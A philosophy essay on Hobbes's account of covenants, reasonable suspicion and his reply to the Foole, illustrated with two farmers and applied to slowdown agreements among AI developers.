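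Another reading is that Hobbes changed his mind and left traces of his older view. Kiesselbach argues that in the early books Hobbes thought that a person who wills a contract physically causes himself to keep it, and that he later saw that this meant contracts could never become void. The *Elements* complicates this argument, since Hobbes already says there that covenants of mutual trust have no effect. But he treats them as failing from the beginning. The *Elements* has no covenant that binds at first and becomes void later, which is what chapter 14 of *Leviathan* describes. On this view, the paragraph in chapter 15 may be left over from 1640. That seems more likely than any reading that makes the two chapters agree, because Hobbes's statement that the validity of covenants begins with a civil power is very hard to soften.

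### Who decides whether a suspicion is reasonable

All three books leave the decision to the person who doubts. In the *Elements*, Hobbes writes that in the state of nature "he that doubteth, shall be judge himself" of whether the other is likely to perform. *De Cive* has almost the same words, and in *Leviathan* people are "judges of the justness of their own fears". If Ben alone decides whether his suspicion is reasonable, any suspicion he has might seem to count as reasonable, which would make the word "reasonable" redundant.

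But a person can be the final judge of a question and still get the answer wrong. In a note to chapter 2 of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that right reason in the state of nature is each man's own reasoning, because without a government nobody can tell right reason from false except by comparing it with his own. He also requires this reasoning to be true, reaching its conclusions by sound steps from true principles. He says that people break the laws of nature through false reasoning, or folly, about what they owe to others. So Ben can still be mistaken, even though he has no superior who can correct him.

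Ben could go wrong in several ways. He might not believe the reason he gives, in which case he has no excuse. He might cite something he already knew on Friday. His real reason might have nothing to do with Ann's intentions. If another farmer has offered him better pay for the week, he has a motive to stay away but no ground for suspicion. Or his evidence might be new and genuine but too weak to show that Ann will probably default.

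Corsa (2011), in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, reads Hobbes as holding that a person must act on the laws that bind in conscience unless he honestly believes that doing so would put his life at risk. Under that test, a man who sincerely trusted nobody would always have an excuse. Hobbes's rule about covenants is stricter. If the man already feared Ann when he promised, that fear does not excuse him from keeping the promise, even if it is sincere.

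Ann can form her own view too. In the same note, Hobbes says that each man's reason is also the measure of another man's reason in matters that concern him. If Ben stays at home and cites a suspicion that Ann finds absurd, she may conclude that he has broken his word. She can't take him to court, but she can refuse to deal with him again and tell the neighbours why. AI developers without a common power over them would be in a similar position. A developer that left a joint slowdown because it suspected a rival could judge its own suspicion reasonable, and the other developers could each judge it unreasonable.

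### Promises that are not covenants

Sometimes Ben doesn't need a suspicion to back out, because he never bound himself. Suppose he tells Ann that he will give her a sack of seed tomorrow. In Hobbes's view, he has only said what he expects to do, and he still has the right to keep the seed. If he says instead that he gives her the sack now, to collect tomorrow, he has transferred the right to it today.

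Hobbes uses the difference between the two sentences to tell whether the speaker has made up his mind. *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes* (Eggers, 2009) quotes his explanation from the *Elements* that a person who promises a gift out of affection alone "deliberateth still", and someone still deliberating has not yet willed anything. In *De Cive*, Hobbes adds that it would be unreasonable to hold generous people to every kind word. They should have time to change their minds, just as the person they promised may come to deserve the gift less. But Hobbes considers someone who often promises and seldom gives guilty of levity, and calls him a "Doson", from the Greek for a man who is always about to give.

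A promise of a free gift, even in the future tense, can bind the giver if something besides his words shows that he means to be bound. Hobbes's example is a man who offers a prize to the winner of a race. If he didn't want the runners to take him at his word, he should not have let them run.

In a contract, words about the future are enough to bind, because each side gives something in exchange for something else. Eggers objects that Hobbes's explanation in the *Elements* can't support this difference between contracts and gifts. A person who promises in exchange for a benefit can change his mind as easily as one who promises a gift, so if unfinished deliberation frees the person who promised a gift, it should also free the person who made a contract.

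The objection is good, but Hobbes gives a better explanation in *Leviathan*. Someone who has already received a benefit in return for his promise must have meant his words to bind him, since otherwise the other party would not have gone first. This explanation fits a sale on credit very well, but it fits the farmers less well because on Sunday neither has received anything except the other's word. That may be part of why Hobbes lets suspicion void covenants of mutual trust but is so strict about ransoms.

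A covenant also requires acceptance. Hobbes says that people cannot make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand the offer and cannot accept it. But he does not always require words. Silence, an action, or holding back from an action can be enough if it shows clearly enough that the person means to contract.

A chief executive who announces that her company intends to delay its next model has not made a covenant with its competitors, because they have accepted nothing and given nothing in return. The company can change its plans without having to show that it suspects anyone. If two developers agreed that each would delay as long as the other did, they would have made a covenant of mutual trust. Either would then need a reasonable suspicion, based on something new, before it could refuse to start delaying.

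### What Ben may hold against Ann

Suppose Ann and Ben shook hands on Friday, and on Sunday evening Ben is deciding whether to go to her field. His evidence matters a great deal under the rule in chapter 14, but if chapter 15 is right, it makes no difference, because the covenant never bound him.

A general rumour is the weakest kind of evidence. If people in the valley have always said that farmers forget their debts after the harvest, Ben heard this before Friday and can't use it. If he first hears it on Saturday, it is new to him, but it is still about farmers in general, and Hobbes asks for a sign that this particular person will not perform. A rumour that Ann has been boasting about getting a free week's work would be stronger evidence, though Ben would have to consider who told him and whether they had anything to gain by it.

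Ben also cannot use Ann's bad character as a reason to back out if he knew about it when he made the bargain. Say she cheated her cousin last year and the whole valley heard. Ben could have refused the bargain or asked for a pledge first. Likewise, a developer that agreed to a joint slowdown with a company it knew had broken earlier promises could not cite that history as its reason for withdrawing.

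The case is harder if Ben learns only on Saturday that Ann cheated her cousin. In *Leviathan* the cause of fear has to arise after the covenant, and the cheating took place a year before. By "some new fact" Hobbes probably means a new deed, since the parallel phrase in *De Cive* is "somewhat done". But the principle behind the restriction favours Ben, because he didn't know about the risk and so never accepted it. The note in *De Cive* also says that a new cause of fear must "appear", and an old deed can first appear after the covenant. Ben therefore has a fair case, though Hobbes doesn't discuss the point.

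The rule mainly concerns hostile acts after Friday. If Ann pulls down Ben's fence on Saturday night and drives off two of his sheep, he has good reason to doubt that she will spend a week working for him. The act need not be violent. Hiring herself out to a third farmer for the week she owes Ben would also count. Hobbes holds that an earlier covenant makes a later one void, because a person who has given away a right cannot give it again. Ann's bargain with the third farmer is therefore void, but Ben can still tell from it what she intends.

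The clearest evidence is a stated refusal. If Ann tells Ben on Sunday that she will not come, she has given the sign that Hobbes describes, and Ben may stay at home. He is not obliged to find out whether she is bluffing to get better terms, because he is the judge of whether she is likely to perform and she has told him that she won't.

But her exact words matter. If she tells him she won't help unless he helps her first, she has only repeated their agreement. If she refuses on Sunday but apologises on Monday, Hobbes does not say whether the old covenant revives. The word "void" suggests that it doesn't and that they would have to make a new one.

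## Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Suppose Ben has spent a week helping Ann harvest her wheat, and she owes him a week's labour when his ripens in a few days. She can't excuse herself by doubting that Ben will do his part, because he has already done it. To justify staying at home, she needs another argument, and in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* Hobbes gives one to a character he calls the Foole.

Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that Hobbes is paraphrasing a psalm about a fool who says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole says in his heart that there is no justice, and sometimes says so aloud.

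### The Foole's argument

The Foole accepts that people make covenants, that they sometimes break them, and that others may call this injustice. He only questions whether injustice is always unreasonable. His argument goes like this:

1. Each person has the care of his own preservation and contentment.
2. So it is not against reason for him to do whatever he thinks will serve them.
3. Breaking a covenant sometimes serves them better than keeping it.
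4. So breaking a covenant is not against reason when it benefits the person who breaks it.
5. If it is not against reason, it is not against justice either, or else justice is not a good thing.

Hobbes can't easily reject the first two steps, since he says in the same chapter that each person's voluntary acts aim at his own good. He mainly disputes the third, so he has to show that nobody can reasonably expect to gain by breaking a covenant.

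The Foole leaves the fear of God out of his argument because he doesn't believe in God. He thinks the argument is strongest when the prize is so large that the winner can ignore what other people say about him and what they can do to him. His main example is an heir who kills his father for the crown. He cites the lawyer Edward Coke, who wrote that a treason conviction does not stop the rightful heir from inheriting and lapses the moment he does, so an heir who gains the crown by killing his father escapes the penalty for treason.

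Ann has only a week's labour to gain, but she can reason in the same way without breaking every promise. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Robson (2015) describes the Foole as deciding case by case and keeping his covenants when that benefits him more than breaking them.

### Two cases without doubt

Before answering, Hobbes sets aside mutual promises where neither side has any security, which he says are not covenants. That leaves cases where the other party has already performed and cases where there is a power to make him perform. Darwall (2008) explains in his lecture notes *Hobbes IV* that in both cases nobody doubts that the other party will do his part.

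The reply is therefore consistent with the rule that reasonable suspicion voids a covenant. That rule protects only a person who must act without knowing whether the other will follow, and Ann knows that Ben has done his part.

Ann can't use Ben's past as an excuse either. Hobbes mentions people who believe in keeping faith except with heretics and habitual promise-breakers. He answers that if the other party's fault is serious enough to release someone from a covenant, it should have stopped her from making it. Hobbes's requirement that a suspicion have a new cause rests on the same idea.

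Ann can be obligated to Ben even without a civil power. Hobbes does say a page earlier that covenants become valid only under such a power, but his reason is the fear of non-performance, and after Ben's week of work neither of them fears that he won't perform. The reply also discusses a person who breaks his covenant "in a condition of war", so Hobbes must think that some covenants hold without a government.

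Kiesselbach notes that almost all of Hobbes's discussion is about the case in which the other party has already performed. He thinks Hobbes found the other case, in which a power will make the other side perform, self-evident, because a party then has little to fear from performing. The Foole can still raise his question under a government, since a court can punish only the breaches it discovers.

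### The confederacy argument

Hobbes first claims only that it is not against reason for Ann to perform. He then argues, in a few steps, for the stronger conclusion that reason requires her to.

Hobbes first argues that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee. Someone who does what he should reasonably expect to lead to his destruction acts unwisely, even if an accident he could not have expected turns it to his benefit. Suppose Ann stays at home, and Ben dies of a fever before he can tell anyone. She escapes the consequences, but she could not have known that she would.

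Next, Hobbes argues that in a state of war nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit. Everyone needs confederates, and each member of a confederacy expects the same defence from it as the others do. A person who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can therefore count only on his own protection. Hobbes adds that whoever breaks a covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks such deceit reasonable.

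A confederacy will therefore admit or keep a known covenant-breaker only by mistake. He may be lucky enough to find people who make that mistake, but he "cannot reasonably reckon upon" it for his safety. He perishes if they turn him out, and if they keep him he survives only because they don't know what is good for them, so in both cases he has acted against the reason of his own preservation.

Ann thus stands to lose much more than Ben's help at the next harvest, since her neighbours may also refuse to defend her when raiders come. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, describes the argument in terms of a change in preferences. If Ann considers only this bargain, she would rather keep the week for herself. Once she considers how a breach would affect the rest of her life, she would rather repay Ben, and if he knows this, he can safely go first.

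Hobbes gives a similar answer to the example of the crown. A rebellion may succeed, but he says nobody can reasonably expect it to. He adds that a man who gains a crown this way teaches others to take it from him the same way.

Vanderschraaf models the argument mathematically. Members of a community repeatedly meet in pairs, and each can perform, double-cross the other, or refuse to deal. Each gets 1 if both perform and 0 if either refuses. A member who double-crosses a performing partner gets 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra gain from cheating.

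Suppose everyone refuses to deal with a person who has cheated. A cheat then gets 1 + *g* once and nothing afterwards, while an honest member gets 1 in every round. Let *p* be the weight of the next round relative to this one. It will be low if the members expect their dealings to end soon. The honest member's total is 1 + *p* + *p*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *p*). An honest member therefore does at least as well as a cheat when *p* is at least *g*/(1 + *g*). If cheating doubles the payoff for one round, *p* must be at least 0.5. If it multiplies the payoff by ten, *p* must be at least 0.9.

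In this model, Hobbes is right if people expect to need one another for long enough. The crown is a hard case for him because only a very long future can outweigh such a large prize. Also, a cheat in the model gets nothing after the others shun him, whereas the Foole's heir hopes to become so powerful that he no longer needs them.

### Secret and very profitable breaches

So far we have assumed that Ann's neighbours know what she did, but she might be able to hide it, for instance by pretending to be ill for the week. Robson quotes Gregory Kavka's summary of the problem, which is that breaking a covenant accords with right reason if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain large enough.

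Suppose that her neighbours' future help is worth a hundred weeks of labour to Ann, and that she would lose all of it if they found her out. She would be foolish to run more than a 1 in 100 chance of discovery to gain one week, but on these figures a smaller chance would be worth taking. Hobbes could reply that she is risking her life, which is worth far more than a hundred weeks. That lowers the acceptable chance, but not to zero, and people in the state of nature have to risk their lives for all sorts of reasons.

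Hobbes's point about foresight doesn't help him here. It counts against someone who breaks a covenant and gets away with it only by luck, but Ann may have good evidence in advance that nobody will find out. She may also know her neighbours well enough to predict their mistakes. Hobbes says nobody can count on other people's errors, but this is a claim about how people behave, and successful swindlers are evidence against it.

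Kiesselbach makes the same complaint, that the reply works only against covenant-breakers whom other people can identify. He quotes Alan Zaitchik, who in 1982 called the reply's problems "so astoundingly obvious that one must wonder how Hobbes dared to give it". Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes came to see the difficulty. In the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, Hobbes cut the words that say a person who breaks a covenant thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so. The cut may support this reading, because those words assume that other people know about the breach. But Hobbes didn't explain the cut or replace the words with a better argument.

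Discovery by one person may not be enough either. Vanderschraaf's result requires common knowledge of who has cheated, which means everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He also ran computer simulations of a community whose members could only tell one another privately whom to avoid, and found that reputation did not deter cheating. Cheats who accused their own victims of cheating did better than honest members, because honest members then shunned the victims. Ann could do this by telling others in the valley that Ben never came to her field.

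Robson tries to strengthen Hobbes's case with psychology. He thinks the Foole most worth answering keeps his policy secret and expects to live a long time. A person with three months to live who can cheat once undetected may well have good reason to do it. The long-lived Foole will probably suffer from guilt. If he gets used to the guilt, he will cheat more often, which raises his risk of being caught. With a 1% chance of discovery each time, he would have about a 40% chance of being caught at least once in fifty breaches. Robson adds that such a person may come to believe that nobody else can be trusted either, which would be hard to live with.

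These are good reasons not to make a habit of cheating. They are weaker against someone who plans to cheat once for an enormous gain, because the risk doesn't accumulate with a single breach and he may decide the gain is worth the guilt. They also go beyond Hobbes's reply, which doesn't mention guilt.

### Kavka's rules

Kavka's solution is to have Ann choose a rule to live by. On his reading, Hobbes's people choose such rules and put avoiding disaster first. Darwall states the rule as keeping covenants except when doing so threatens one's life. He contrasts Kavka's reading with a simpler one, on which Hobbes thinks that breaking a covenant never has the best expected result. The secret breach is a counterexample to the simpler reading, but not obviously to Kavka's.

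Darwall compares judging each promise separately to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has a great many chambers. He adds that Ann's neighbours may be able to tell whether she judges promises this way. If they can, she may need to stop doing so to get a reputation for keeping faith.

A passage just after the reply gives this reading some support. Hobbes distinguishes a just man, who takes all the care he can that his actions are just, from an unjust man who behaves well out of fear or for "the apparent benefit". Kiesselbach sees this as a lapse, because Hobbes is supposed to base justice on self-interest. On Kavka's reading it need not be one, because Ann could have a selfish reason to become the sort of person who doesn't calculate each time.

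However, she may still meet a case where she is sure that a breach would benefit her. If she adopted the rule only for her own good, it is unclear why she should follow it then. She might also choose a rule that allows a breach when the gain is huge and there is almost no risk. Kavka's defenders can answer that people are too quick to believe they have found such a case. That is probably true, and it makes the exception dangerous for most people, but it doesn't show that someone who has judged the case correctly would be irrational to use it.

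Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, suggests that Hobbes had only partly worked out a related thought, that it can be prudent to prevent yourself from being fully prudent in the future. This would help Ben if Ann could bind herself on Friday, perhaps by leaving her best horse with him until she has done her week. It helps him less if she only makes a resolution, because she can drop it once her wheat is in. David Gauthier built a theory of constrained choice around dispositions to keep agreements.

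### Hampton's problem and Gilboa's criticism

Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), worries that Hobbes's reply undermines his case for a sovereign. Pomona College's *Hobbes's Laws of Nature* (2010), a course handout, quotes her example of Alice, who is to give Bill a horse and then receive his cow. If Hobbes is right, it is rational for Bill to hand over the cow once he has the horse. Alice can work this out, so if Bill is rational, it is rational for her to go first. People in the state of nature could then make and keep covenants with one another, and would seem not to need a sovereign.

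In her own account, Hampton blames shortsightedness. Many people don't see the long-term benefits of keeping faith, and those who do become wary because they can't tell which kind of person they are dealing with. This explains how it can be foolish for Ann to cheat Ben and yet reasonable for Ben to fear that she will. The reply to the Foole is about what Ann has reason to do, but Ben has to predict what she will do. Hampton's account also fits Hobbes's remark that words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger.

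Hampton's account is a good answer to the worry that Hobbes's reply proves too much, but it requires people to be shortsighted to just the right degree. As Zenzinger observes, they must be irrational enough to fall into war and rational enough to agree on a way out of it. The account also doesn't resolve the problem of the secret breach, since Ann isn't being shortsighted if she has looked far ahead and sees that nobody will ever find out.

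In *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* (2000), David Gilboa rejects Kavka's and Hampton's reconstructions but still thinks Hobbes is correct to call covenant-keeping rational. He is right to separate these questions, since Hobbes's conclusion could be true even if neither Kavka nor Hampton has found a good argument for it. But anyone who claims that keeping covenants is always rational still has to explain why Ann should repay Ben when a breach would be safe and profitable.

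*Reason and Justice* (2024) argues that commentators have found Hobbes's answer so vague because of a tension between what John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable. Roughly, a rational person pursues her own ends effectively, and a reasonable person is willing to keep fair terms if others do. If Ann secretly cheats Ben, we can easily say that she has been unreasonable in Rawls's sense, but Hobbes wanted to show that she has also been irrational, which is much harder.

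### A Foole who declares his policy

In *Hobbes and the Foole* (1997), Hoekstra thinks readers have asked too much of the reply. As Kiesselbach summarises his view, Hobbes wants to show only that it is irrational to declare openly that you will break covenants when doing so benefits you. Springborg reports that Hoekstra distinguishes a Silent Foole, who keeps the doctrine to himself, from an Explicit Foole, who announces it, and a Flagrant Foole, whose conduct flouts justice so blatantly that it amounts to an announcement.

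Hobbes's argument is very strong against the Explicit Foole. If Ann told her neighbours that she saw nothing wrong with cheating people who helped her, they would be foolish to rely on her. The English text also supports Hoekstra, since Hobbes writes of someone who "declares he thinks it reason to deceive those that help him". The argument also applies to the Flagrant Foole, and so to many breaches that nobody announces. If Ann breaks her promise by sitting on her porch all week in full view of Ben's field, her neighbours can infer her views from what she does.

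But as Springborg points out, Hobbes introduces the Foole as someone who speaks in his heart, and only "sometimes" with his tongue. She argues that Hobbes had something worse in mind than talking too much, since the Latin *Leviathan* calls the Foole *insipiens*, which she takes to mean a madman whose rebellion destroys him and his people. Robson cites Peter Hayes's blunter objection that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one".

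Hoekstra's reading probably gives Hobbes his best argument, but that argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. Hobbes concludes that keeping covenants is a rule of reason, and he doesn't limit this to covenants that people would notice you breaking. His argument supports a narrower rule, that Ann should repay Ben if others are likely to find out when she doesn't and she needs their help.

### Detection and exclusion among AI developers

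Suppose two AI developers agree that the first will delay a training run by six months and that the second will then do the same. If the second uses those six months to catch up and then refuses to delay, it is in the Foole's position. Its rival has already performed, so it can't claim to fear that the rival won't. If the first developer hesitates before starting its delay, it is not in the Foole's position, because it fears that the second won't reciprocate. If the two had instead agreed to hold back together month by month, each could still doubt that the other would comply in later months.

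Hobbes's reply gives the second developer a reason to keep its word only if others would detect a breach and exclude the developer for it. Detection looks easier among a handful of companies under constant scrutiny than in a large valley. A company can't secretly release a product to the public. It could hide a training run more easily, since the run happens inside its own data centres, although employees might talk. It might also admit to the run and argue that the agreement didn't cover it.

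Rivals would then have to agree about what had happened. Several companies might each suspect a breach privately without knowing whether the others did too, and the accused company might accuse them in turn. Vanderschraaf's simulations suggest that reputation works badly in such conditions. A public finding by an inspector all the companies had accepted beforehand would come much closer to the common knowledge his result requires.

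Exclusion is a bigger problem for Hobbes's argument. A person shut out of every confederacy in a state of war will probably die, but a developer can survive without its competitors' goodwill as long as it has customers, staff and computing power. Its rivals could refuse further agreements with it. But if only four companies matter and one has cheated, a slowdown among the other three lets the cheat pull further ahead, so they may decide they have to invite it back. Hobbes says a breaker can't count on others to readmit him, because readmitting him would be a mistake. Among AI developers, readmission might not be a mistake, and the breaker could anticipate it.

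Employees, customers and governments could impose a more serious penalty if they cared about the breach. A developer that expected to lose many of its best researchers would have something like Ann's reason to repay Ben. But the penalty might not deter a developer that believed a few months' lead would keep its rivals from ever catching up. As in the Foole's case of the crown, the prize would be very large, and the developer would not expect to need anyone's trust after winning it. Hobbes would answer that the developer can't reasonably expect to win such a prize, and that its breach would teach its rivals to try the same thing.

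## Later disputes over what kind of duty this is

Suppose Ben has farmed for ten years among raiders. He has kept his barn locked and sometimes raided them to get by, and on Hobbes's rules he did nothing wrong. In the eleventh year the raiding stops, and Ben has good grounds to expect that his neighbours will go on dealing fairly with him. Most readers of Hobbes would say that Ben must now deal fairly with them too, but they disagree about whether he had this duty all along and the danger only suspended it, or whether he has just acquired it.

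The answer affects what Ben owed in the meantime. Suppose that in the fourth year Ann proposed a shared night watch, which might have ended the raids, and Ben didn't bother to reply. He may have neglected his duty if he already had one, but otherwise he was at most unwise.

### A duty that exists all along

In *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* (1938), A. E. Taylor argued that readers had confused the question of why a person ought to behave as a good citizen with the question of what could induce him to do so if knowing that he ought to is not enough. He thought that Hobbes's talk of personal advantage answers only the second question. On Taylor's reading, a person ought to obey because he has given his word, expressly or tacitly. Taylor called this "a very strict deontology", meaning a theory on which some acts are duties whatever the agent gains or loses by them.

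Taylor takes most of his evidence from *De Cive*. Hobbes calls the laws of nature dictates and never calls them counsels. In chapter 14 he explains that people follow a counsel because of the merits of what it advises, but obey a command because of the will of the person who gives it. In a note to the same chapter, he says that a man ought to perform "for his promise' sake", and that the law then compels him through fear of punishment. Taylor thought this was perhaps the most important sentence Hobbes wrote about obligation, because it puts the obligation before the threat.

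Taylor also relied on Hobbes's statement that the laws of nature bind in conscience even before there is a sovereign. He took Hobbes's exception, that they do not always bind in action, to mean only that these laws are reciprocal. On his reading, they require peace with people who also want it, and without a common power each person has to judge for himself who does.

According to *Rehabilitating Hobbes* (1998), Taylor's arguments were thin and no Hobbes scholar responded to them at the time. Howard Warrender worked out a similar position much more fully in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1957). He separated the ground of an obligation, which is what makes it an obligation, from its validating conditions, which must hold before it operates on a particular person. For example, the person must be able to know the law and to have a sufficient motive for keeping it, and must have sufficient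 security. On this view, Ben is rather like an army reservist, who may spend ten years at home but doesn't have to enlist again when he is called up.

Warrender holds that a government removes the dangers that would otherwise invalidate people's existing obligations, rather than creating a new kind of obligation. This fits Hobbes's remark that a covenant becomes void "upon" suspicion.

It is difficult to say what grounds the duty. Hobbes defines a law as the word of someone with a right to command, and he says that sovereigns have duties under the law of nature although no human being commands them. Taylor concluded that the duty rests on God's command. But in Hobbes's account, people use reason to work out which conduct preserves life, and it is hard to see how they could also use it to discover that someone has commanded that conduct. Atheists are also a problem for Taylor's view, because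 Hobbes places them outside God's kingdom. Taylor himself couldn't see how God's irresistible power could create a moral obligation, because God has the same power over animals and they have no obligations.

The theological reading still has defenders. In *The Laws of Nature are the Laws of God in Leviathan*, Martinich argues, against John Deigh's chapter in the 2016 *Oxford Handbook of Hobbes*, that these laws impose obligations because God commands them. Warrender's distinction doesn't depend on this reading, since someone who thinks the duty has a different ground can still treat security as a condition for the duty to operate.

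### Obligations that come from one's own act

Hobbes says in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that a person has no obligation unless it comes from "some act of his own". Yet in chapter 15 he says that the laws of nature always oblige in conscience, whatever a person has done. Bertram (2008), in *Puzzling about Hobbes and obligation*, imagines a newcomer to an anarchy in which everyone else keeps the laws of nature. The newcomer would apparently have to keep them too, though he had done nothing to create that obligation.

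Some commentators have looked for a suitable act. M. M. Goldsmith proposed in 1966 that the act is the person's own discovery that the laws exist and are necessary. Barry (1968), in *Warrender and His Critics*, called this "at best, a rather weak joke". Michael LeBuffe suggested in 2003 that the laws oblige people who understand them as means to what they want and therefore form the will to follow them. Sadler, in *The Laws of Nature as Moral Norms in Hobbes' Leviathan*, replies that Hobbes clearly doesn't think moral norms can be whatever a person happens to will. If they could be, Ben could get rid of his duty by changing his mind.

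Barry's own solution is to read chapter 21 literally. He argues that in *Leviathan* giving up a right is by definition the only way to come under an obligation, and that the context shows the "act of his own" is the making of a covenant. He faults Warrender for ignoring this definition. If Barry is right, the laws of nature put Ben under no obligation in the strict sense, during the raids or after them. But Hobbes writes that these laws "oblige", and Barry notes that Hobbes does so again later in the book.

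Bertram considers a less drastic solution, distinguishing general duties from special ones. Everyone has general duties, such as seeking peace, but a person acquires special duties to particular people only by his own act. The statement in chapter 21 would then be about special duties. In the discussion that followed, Bertram decided instead that Hobbes's use of "oblige" for the laws of nature was an "unhelpful muddying of the waters".

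His original solution seems better. In chapter 21 Hobbes discusses what subjects owe a sovereign they have authorised, which is clearly a special duty. Hobbes also needs a distinction like this elsewhere, because he limits injustice to breach of covenant but thinks people who have made no covenant can still break the laws of nature.

### Nagel and Gauthier on self-interest

Thomas Nagel reached the opposite conclusion to Taylor in *Hobbes's Concept of Obligation* (1959). Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, quotes Nagel's claim that "genuine moral obligation plays no part in *Leviathan* at all". Nagel reads Hobbes as holding that people can act voluntarily only when they aim at their own good. For Nagel, a moral obligation is something people take into account when they deliberate, and it must be able to conflict with self-interest. He therefore concludes that the people Hobbes describes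 cannot have moral obligations, and that what Hobbes calls moral obligation is advice about staying alive.

The text gives Nagel considerable support. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it, and he defines a law of nature as a rule that forbids a man to destroy his own life. Nagel's reading also offers a simple explanation of why danger releases people from acting on these laws. On this reading, Ben's only reason for keeping them is to survive, and among raiders he has to lock his barn to survive.

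David Gauthier tried to leave more room for obligation in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). He argued that people undertake obligations for prudent reasons, but that "this does not make obligation a prudential concept". A man might borrow money purely for his own benefit and still owe it when repaying it no longer benefits him. But Gauthier conceded that Hobbes recognises only prudent reasons for acting, and he concluded that Hobbes's theory contains no moral obligation proper. As Worsnip points out, the concession undoes the distinction. If the borrower has only prudent reasons, he has no reason to repay the money once doing so is against his interest.

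Worsnip's main objection to both men is that they cannot explain what it means to lay down a right. Hobbes says that someone who has given up a right is bound not to hinder those who benefit from it. If obligation were only prudence, Ben would keep all his liberty after making a promise and merely use it more carefully. The problem is serious because Hobbes bases his whole account of covenants on the transfer of rights. It matters less for Ben's dealings with neighbours to whom he has promised nothing, which is where Nagel's reading is strongest.

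### Kavka's copper rule and Lloyd's reciprocity

Gregory Kavka also grounds the laws of nature in self-interest, but he applies the test to rules rather than single acts, as he does in defending Hobbes against the Foole. He sums up the rules that Hobbes's people have reason to adopt as the "copper rule", which requires them to do unto others as others do unto them. The golden rule, by contrast, requires people to treat others as they would like to be treated, whatever those others do. Hobbes quotes the golden rule in chapter 14, but he attaches it to a law that requires people to give up their right to everything only "when others are so too", meaning willing to do the same.

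On this reading, Ben has followed one rule for eleven years. It let him lock out people who robbed him, and it now requires him to be fair to people who are fair to him. No duty has to revive or begin, because the rule was always conditional.

The copper rule fits Hobbes's exception for action well but leaves out some of what he says. It doesn't require anyone to make the first move. If Ben and Ann each wait for the other to behave well, both comply with the rule and the war goes on, whereas Hobbes's first law requires them to seek peace wherever they have hope of it. The rule also depends on how others have behaved, while Hobbes's test is whether they can be relied on from now on. Read literally, the rule would permit Ben to answer cruelty with cruelty, which Hobbes forbids even in war. Kavka could add rules to deal with these cases, but then the copper rule would no longer sum up the laws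 of nature.

S. A. Lloyd denies that self-interest is the foundation of the laws of nature in *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009). According to Worsnip, she holds that a person acts against reason when he does something he would judge others unjustified in doing. She derives the laws of nature from this principle and thinks they serve the good of humanity, sometimes to the detriment of the person who keeps them. Her reading fits Hobbes's summary of these laws in chapter 15, where he tells people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves.

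Worsnip distinguishes this kind of reciprocity from the kind that depends on what others can be expected to do. To apply Lloyd's principle, Ben starts by asking what he would think of Ann if she acted as he means to act, rather than whether she will keep the rules. He wouldn't blame her for locking her barn when there are thieves around, so he may lock his. He probably would blame her for ignoring an offer that might end the raids with little sacrifice on her part, so he should have answered her offer. The principle applies in full during the raids, but it demands less.

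Lloyd can also solve the puzzle about chapter 21, because she says that the laws of nature impose duties and that only obligations depend on consent. Chapter 13 is a problem for her, because Hobbes says there that in the war of all against all the notions of right and wrong "have there no place" and that force and fraud are the cardinal virtues. Worsnip argues that Hobbes is denying that any moral duties exist in the state of nature, not just saying that they are lighter there. He also asks why Ben should feel guilty in conscience about avoiding his own ruin if he ought to avoid it.

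The question about guilt does not seem to count against Lloyd's view, since on Lloyd's principle Ben has nothing to feel guilty about when he protects himself. The objection from chapter 13 is harder to answer. Lloyd can point out that Hobbes condemns cruelty even in war, but Worsnip replies that prudence is enough to rule out pointless cruelty, since it does not benefit the person who commits it.

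### Whether covenants bind against self-interest

Worsnip's 2015 proposal combines parts of the older views. He thinks that people in the state of nature have only self-interested reasons, including for making a covenant to leave it. But once made, the covenant gives them obligations that hold whether or not keeping them is in their interest. He compares them to a man who takes up a sport only for glory. The man may still think that by entering the game he has committed himself not to cheat, even if nobody would ever find out.

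Worsnip supports this with a passage in chapter 21 about dangerous orders. Hobbes says that a subject may refuse a dangerous office unless his refusal would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. Since the sovereign can punish him in either case, refusing might be just as risky where Hobbes permits it as where he forbids it. The obligation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the subject's safety.

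Worsnip thinks that Hobbes, in his reply to the Foole, uses "reason" in the Foole's own sense to persuade selfish people that keeping covenants is usually in their interest. If so, the duty to keep a covenant survives even when the reply fails, as it may when a breach is secret and profitable. Even if Ann could cheat Ben without anyone finding out, she would still owe him her week of work, because he has already done his. Worsnip admits that this makes her an exception to his claim that there are no obligations without a civil power. On his account, neither farmer was bound when they shook hands, and Ann became bound when Ben did his work.

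Eggers had attacked an earlier version of this position, which Barry and D. D. Raphael put forward in the 1960s. He objects that Hobbes makes keeping covenants a law of nature and defends that law on grounds of prudence, because covenants would be useless without it. Hobbes also argues that a person who breaks a covenant contradicts himself, because he wills the same act done and not done at the same time. Taylor had compared this argument with Kant's ethics, but Eggers rejects it because the promise and the breach happen at different times. If Ann meant to help when she promised and changed her mind a week later, she acted in bad faith but did not contradict herself.

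Eggers's most important objection is about motives. If having promised can't by itself move people to act, it seems pointless to tell them that they ought to keep a promise for that reason alone. Taylor had pointed to the just man in *De Cive*, who does just things because the law commands them. Eggers replies that the just man of the *Elements* has a natural inclination to keep his promises, and that an unjust man is supposed to have the same duty without that inclination.

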